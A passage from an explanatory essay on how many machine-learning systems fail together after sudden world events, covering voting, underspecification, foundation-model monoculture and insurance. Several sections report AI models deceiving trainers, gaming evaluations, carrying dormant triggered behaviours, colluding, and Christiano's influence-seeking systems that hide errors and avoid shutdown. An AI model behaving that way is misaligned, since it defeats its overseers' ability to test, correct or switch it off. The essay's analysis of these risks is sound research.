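Numbers matter most for the last one. Masks would have raised wrongful refusals at a busy border post from about 120 a day to about 4,000. If each takes an officer two minutes, the work rises from four hours a day to 133, or from half a shift to about 17 shifts.

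Expert corrections need far fewer people, so EDF could use them to fix its forecasts in 2020. Banks also use them when setting aside money for loans that may go bad, as accounting rules require. If their models miss a new risk, staff add an extra amount, called an overlay, by hand. In 2024 the European Central Bank praised banks that did this carefully, for example by re-rating all their clients on the assumption of higher carbon levies. But a significant minority of banks did not account for new risks at all, and some claimed that their old models already covered them.

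Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2024* describes weaknesses in the overlays. Some banks add one general amount for a wide range of risks, so nobody can check whether it covers each of them. Some rely too much on expert judgement to set the amount. Others add the money without reconsidering which loans have become riskier.

Skilled people were also scarce in 2020. In the Bank of England's survey, Bholat and colleagues found that banks reported harm to their models and to the staffing of their machine learning work, including hiring and keeping skilled employees. Only 16% had increased funding or staff for the models they were already running, and about as many had cut funding or staff.

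### Why an older version does not help

A careful supplier releases a new version to a few customers first and compares their results with everyone else's. Suppose ten of 1,000 bakeries get a new ordering program and throw away 12% of their bread, while the others throw away 5%. The supplier stops the release and restores the old version. *Best Practices for Regression-free Machine Learning Model Migrations* (Chi, 2021) similarly advises engineers who move models from one system to another to track the key performance figures and make sure they don't slip.

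On the first day of a lockdown, waste might jump to 30% at all 1,000 bakeries. Comparing the two versions of the model would show no difference, because both were trained on data from before the lockdown. If a release goes out that week, engineers may blame it for the failure and spend days undoing it.

An older version might still do better if it was simpler, for the reasons Gayler gives. Releasing the repair in stages is also useful, since someone will probably have written it in a hurry.

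### Rival models and majority votes

Taking a majority vote among several models can help a great deal, but the gain depends on how often they make the same mistake. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, tested 48 AI-written versions of one program on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents worked from.

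Voting still reduced failures on average, from 387 inputs for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three. About two-thirds of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. The other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a typical single version, so a user with an unlucky choice of three would have got no protection.

Voting did less well in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, so the right answer was nearly always there, but voting often rejected it. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since a user would have to know beforehand which model was best.)

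*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

None of these studies involved a world event. An event would probably make things worse, because rival models trained on text from the same years all lack the same news. The French Saturday model helped because it was wrong in the opposite direction from the others, but that is hard to arrange in advance because nobody knows which direction will be right.

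### Layers of protection that fail together

Developers of AI systems often stack several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much this protection depends on whether the safeguards fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently, all ten fail in one in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

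Dung and Mai then checked seven alignment techniques, which are ways of making an AI system behave as its developers intend, against seven conditions that could make them fail. The conditions included a sudden jump in AI abilities and models that learn early to deceive their trainers. Three of the cheapest techniques were training on people's ratings of a model's answers, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Five conditions could make all three fail, and a sixth, collusion between AI systems, could make the last two fail.

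The condition most like a world event is when a model behaves well in the situations it met in training but dangerously in others. Six of the seven techniques were vulnerable to it. Dung and Mai recommend more research on a pair of techniques with mostly different weaknesses: debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations directly. But by their own assessment, both are vulnerable to this condition, so the pair might not help much when the world changes.

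These judgements are based on theory, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Their paper is also inconsistent in places. Its text describes one technique, iterated amplification, as vulnerable to deception and collusion, but its summary table lists it as vulnerable to neither. Still, the judgements are a better guide than counting safeguards without considering which weaknesses they share.

### Tests on later data, and drills

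Developers can test a model more realistically by using data from a later period than the one it learned from. *Credit Scoring for Micro-Loans* (2019) trained models on loans up to a certain date and tested them on the most recent 20%. The models consistently scored better on random test sets drawn from the whole period, but those scores were probably too high, since a random set includes loans made in the same weeks as the training examples. Lenders can also use the PSI to compare a recent sample with the training data before they know who has repaid, as *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) describes.

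Testing on later data catches slow drift, but it shows how a sudden event will affect a model only if the later period contains one. The French load model would have passed such a test on any period before the lockdown.

Developers can now test models on data from 2020, and there is some evidence that success in one shock carries over to another. Self-updating models of French electricity demand beat a fixed model in the 2020 lockdown and again in the energy-saving winter of 2022–23. Both shocks reduced demand, though, so these results are weak evidence of how the models would handle a sudden rise.

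A drill in which staff switch the model off and work without it would test the fallback. The best evidence for drills predates the wide use of machine learning. Chrysler had to set its clocks forward in a test to learn that its security system would trap people inside. There seem to be no published measurements from a planned drill with a machine learning model. The closest case is Michigan's pause of its sepsis alerts in April 2020, but neither published account of the pause reports how many cases staff found without the alerts.

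A bakery could run a cheap drill to find out whether anyone there still knows how to decide the order by hand. The head baker would do it one Tuesday a month, and the shop would compare the waste and empty shelves with those on other Tuesdays. The results would be too optimistic, because the baker's experience is of ordinary Tuesdays and a shop that got stuck could ring another branch for advice. Testing what happens when every branch is stuck would mean switching off all 1,000 programs on the same morning, and few customers would agree to that.

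## Could one foundation model fail everywhere in the same week?

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, and many companies build different applications on the same one. One company uses it to answer customers, another to file invoices, and a third to write code. If a world event exposed a flaw in the model, all of them could have trouble at once, and hardly any would have practised working without the model.

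A failure on that scale requires four conditions:

1. Many deployments inherit the same flaw from the model.
2. Testing before release misses the flaw.
3. An event reaches most of these deployments within days.
4. Repair takes so long that the harm comes first.

There is fairly good evidence that applications inherit flaws from their foundation model and that tests miss some of them. It is much less clear that one event could reach most deployments, because they are used for such different tasks. A failure everywhere in the same week is therefore unlikely, but a failure in several thousand places is easier to imagine and could still do a lot of damage.

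### What applications inherit

The worry about inherited flaws dates from 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by a large group of Stanford researchers, warned that a foundation model's defects pass to every model adapted from it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 review of open problems, raised the same concern about AI agents built on one model. By February 2026, at least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

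An experiment by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, helps to show how much of a foundation model's behavior survives adaptation. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times on the same text, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. They then adapted each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well on the ordinary test.

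The researchers also tested each model for gender bias, such as rating "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". They measured how closely each model's associations followed the real share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the bias was much stronger in some of the 100 models than in others.

Models adapted from the same version of BERT resembled each other. The F statistic compares the variation between the five groups with the variation inside them, and it would be about 1 if the starting version made no difference. Here it was 9.66. With 20 models in each group, that implies the starting version accounted for about 30% of the variation in the habit, and the adaptation for the other 70%. (Five starting versions are very few, so the 30% is rough.)

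Those results show only partial inheritance, in small models from years ago. Companies now often adapt a foundation model just by writing instructions for it, which leaves the weights unchanged, so their copies probably have more in common than those older models did.

Even copies with identical weights don't always fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes agents forecasting the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.679. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent forecasters that would be equally useful:

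effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

Ten agents on one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The figure was 1.2 for Mistral's models and 1.6 for Meta's Llama. A market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time and a single agent 70.2%. The gap is well within the margin of error, so the other nine agents did not measurably improve accuracy.

Rival models also make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The study's definition of an error inflates these figures. It subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the forecast probability, so two models that always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Some of the correlation must therefore come from events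 that surprised every model. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* warns about this kind of dependence on the choice of baseline.

An inherited flaw can do harm without any world event. *Monoculture Robust Learning* summarises research suggesting that when many decision-makers build on the same foundation model, they are more likely to all reject the same people.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

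Tests miss flaws partly because of underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues' term for when one training procedure could produce many models with equally good test scores. Which of these models the developer gets depends on chance, and they may behave very differently in conditions the test didn't cover.

An epidemic model makes a simple example. In the early days, the number of cases grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the number of people each patient infects per day and D is how many days a patient stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.45 and D is 4, it is also 0.2. Early case counts can't distinguish the two versions, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second only 12%. (These values are my-own-size illustrations of the problem; D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of settings whose peaks differed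 by orders of magnitude.)

D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in much larger models. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random numbers. They also took one model that had already learned from a far larger collection of photos and adapted it 30 times. They then tested all 80 on ordinary photos and on altered or unusual ones. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets:

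| Photos | 50 standard models | 30 broadly trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The standard models' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photos as on ordinary ones, and a model's score on ordinary photos was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease also performed alike on pictures from the types of camera in their training data, but diverged on pictures from a type not in that data.

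Training models separately therefore gives some protection against all of them failing at once. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that fails after a certain event, and no test reveals which. If 50 companies each train their own model, about five of the models fail when the event comes. If all 50 use copies of one model, there is a 90% chance that none fails and a 10% chance that they all do. The average number of failures is five either way, as in the beta-factor model.

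Training separate models doesn't help if the mistake comes from the training data, because every model learns it. This seems to have happened with the French electricity models and the face recognition programs, since programs built by different people got worse together.

Other testing problems are specific to recent models. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Experiments have also shown that a behaviour tied to a date or a piece of news can stay dormant through testing. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* that developers who tune their models to the same few benchmarks may make them more alike.

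### Why many deployments would keep working

The table above is also evidence against a general failure. The broadly trained models beat the standard ones by about 10 points on ordinary photos and by 26 to 42 points on altered and unusual ones. Foundation models are trained on even more varied data, so input changes that would break a narrow model may not break them.

But broad training helps less when the correct answer changes, which doesn't happen when a photo of a chair is blurred. A model can't learn from 2024 text who governs Venezuela in 2026. The broadly trained models also shared many of their remaining mistakes. On objects in unusual settings, two of them gave the same answer about 75% of the time, but each was right only 52% of the time. At least 23% of their answers were therefore identical mistakes, which is nearly half of each model's mistakes.

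Applications built on one model also differ in their instructions, tools and the questions people ask them. A change of president affects a news assistant but hardly affects a program that sorts invoices. A tool such as web search can correct what the model learned in training, as it eventually did for ChatGPT after Maduro's capture.

Companies don't all run the same version either. Nearly three years after Epic replaced its sepsis model, more than 100 organisations were still using the original. Running different versions spreads the risk, but the delay also shows how long a repair can take to reach everyone.

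How quickly a model can be repaired depends heavily on where it runs. A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers. In *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society's magazine, Marsh McLennan cyber analyst Matthew Berninger compares this kind of model to a shop. If the shop closes, all its customers go without, but the supplier can fix the problem for all of them in one place. A company that downloads a model with a bug has the bug in its own copy. The supplier can publish a better version, but each company has to install it.

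Some harm also remains after the repair. The same article cites a man in Norway whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered his children. Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter, another reinsurance broker, said that OpenAI could apparently block the claim from appearing but not erase it from its data.

### An illustrative estimate

Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate how many deployments a world event would break, but multiplying three shares gives a sense of scale. **All the inputs here are illustrative.** Suppose there are a million deployments in total:

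| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that use one particular model | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Share of those whose work the event affects | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Share of those with no search and no person checking | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Deployments that fail, out of all | 0.02% | 0.6% | 9% |
| Number out of a million | 200 | 6,000 | 90,000 |

Even the high case is far from "everywhere". But the faulty CrowdStrike file of July 2024 crashed under 1% of Windows machines and still caused trouble around the world because of which organizations used them. Six thousand failures would matter far more in hospitals than in recipe apps.

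The calculation could be too low for two reasons. First, it counts only one model's users, but rival models may have the same flaw, as when every main assistant still named Francis as Pope. If 80% of deployments had the flaw, the middle case would rise from 0.6% to 2.4%. Second, it assumes that the shares are independent. If the event mostly affects unchecked applications, more will fail than calculated.

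How long deployments fail matters as well as how many fail. Suppose that 4,800 of the 6,000 failing deployments use a hosted model, which the supplier fixes in two days, and the other 1,200 use downloaded copies, which their owners take 60 days on average to fix. The hosted deployments would have 9,600 days of failure in total and the downloaded ones 72,000, so a fifth of the deployments would account for 88% of the failure time.

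### When failures cause other failures

In the estimate, the event breaks each deployment separately. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a worse case in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, under the name "correlated automation failure". It would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack:

1. The shock pushes a few automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for, and they fail.
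2. Their failures make the disturbance larger.
3. The larger disturbance pushes more systems outside their training conditions, and those fail too.
4. Frightened people make mistakes of their own, and the usual incentives for cooperating break down.

How far failures spread depends on how many more each one causes. If the average is 0.5, ten initial failures lead to 20 in total (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). At 0.9 they lead to 100. At 1 or more, the failures continue until few vulnerable systems are left. Nobody has measured this number for AI systems, and none of the cases from 2020 was clearly a cascade. The closest was Amazon's apparent change to how it ranked sellers, which disrupted other companies' bidding programs. Amazon never confirmed the change.

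Christiano's scenario combines this chain of malfunctions with the possibility that training produces systems that seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to get it. Such systems would be useful and look harmless while people could still correct or replace them. Once a crisis had gone so far that society could not recover, they would have no more reason to behave well. Christiano thought it very plausible that training would produce such systems by default, but did not know how often.

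Only the change of conduct requires a system to have goals. A bakery's ordering program can order the wrong amount of bread in a lockdown without having any, and every failure described so far is of that kind. Such failures are easier to repair. When French engineers adjusted their electricity model for the changed conditions, they had little data and little time, but the model did not work against them. A system that seeks influence would have a reason to hide its errors, pass the engineers' tests and avoid being switched off. Christiano considers the scenario worse than an ordinary accident mainly because such systems would still be there afterwards.

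A failure that doesn't come from models pursuing goals can still be hard to repair if the repair depends on the systems that failed. Engineers who write all their code with an assistant may find that it has the same flaw as the product they are trying to fix. The remedy is to keep some way of working without the assistant, which Christiano expected to be very expensive on a large scale.

Christiano also pointed out that people who are good at fixing small failures may never see a medium-sized one. They would then have little warning before a failure too large to fix.

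### Will advanced systems be alike?

Influence-seeking systems could change their behaviour at the same time only if many of them had the same tendency. Since 2020, AI safety researchers have debated how likely that is. The argument that the systems would be similar is mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival. Those that do compete will probably copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will also use their first advanced system to help build the next, which may inherit its tendencies.

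If that is right, advanced systems will either nearly all behave as their developers intend or nearly all fail to. In the second case, there would be few well-behaved systems to help against the others. Misbehaving systems could also find it easy to coordinate and might wait until they could all act at once, so people would see fewer early warnings.

Critics accept that developers will use similar methods but expect them to adapt their models with different data for different jobs. They think good behaviour depends a lot on that adaptation. Supporters reply that a sufficiently general system can already do the jobs, so adaptation only specifies which one to do. The BERT experiment favours the critics, since adaptation accounted for most of the variation in one unwanted behaviour, but BERT was far too limited to be the general system supporters have in mind.

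Critics also doubt that similar systems would cooperate easily. People are built alike and still fight, and two identical systems could compete for the same resource. Similarity also wouldn't remove every early warning, because a system that was bad at deceiving people would still get caught, and researchers might find a deceptive one during training.

### What insurers are afraid of

Insurers have a financial reason to ask whether many AI systems will fail together. In November 2025, three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, were asking regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims (TechRepublic, *Insurers Get Risk Averse With AI Coverage*, 2025). A year later, AI exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, 2026).

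Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers may be able to absorb one company's very large loss, but they can't easily price a mistake by an AI provider that causes losses at many companies. Gallagher Re warned in a report quoted by *The Royal Gazette* that a critical flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once.

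A calculation with invented figures shows why the failure of a shared model is so hard to insure. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, which is an expected loss of $10,000 per customer. If the losses are independent, the insurer will hardly ever have more than 20 claims in a year, so it needs about $20 million in reserve. If investors want 8% a year for providing that money, the reserve costs $1,600 per customer, and the insurer can charge about $11,600. If all 1,000 customers depend on one model and lose the money together, the expected loss is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. That costs $80,000 per customer and raises the price to about $90,000.

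In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used insurers' public statements to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found no product that covers the losses when one provider's failure affects many customers. By their criteria, such losses are not independent, have no clear maximum and would cost more to insure than customers would pay.

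Leung and colleagues expect companies to first use more than one provider and negotiate contract terms for compensation. Companies in the same industry might then set up joint insurance pools. Bonds that pay out after a disaster would need an agreed trigger, and one based on a provider's outage might not match its customers' losses. A government guarantee, like the US one for terrorism insurance, seemed the least likely to come soon because no large AI loss had yet created pressure for one.

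Not everyone in the industry expects such a loss. At an actuaries' meeting in spring 2025, Rich McCauley of Guy Carpenter said that CyberCube and Cyence, two leading firms that model cyber disasters, agreed that AI was not yet used widely enough to be a single point of failure. They expected AI to make ordinary cyberattacks more frequent and more severe. That was more than a year ago, and AI use has grown since. But the title of a 2026 article by the insurer Allianz, *AI Risk: Rising fast, but losses still lag behind*, suggests that large claims had not yet arrived. Brokers and specialist insurers also make money by selling cover. In Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*, a co-founder of Armilla, which sells AI insurance, called systemic AI losses a question of when, not whether.

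Most of the insurers' examples start with the supplier, such as a faulty update, a security hole or an outage, and world events get less attention. Leung and colleagues rate model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes and the training data become outdated, as fully insurable, with independent losses. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered drift since 2018, and a companion study of 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 found none caused by it. But it is doubtful that losses are independent when a single event causes the drift. An insurer that had sold this cover to the 26 banks in the Bank of England's survey could have faced claims from nine of them within the first five months of the pandemic.
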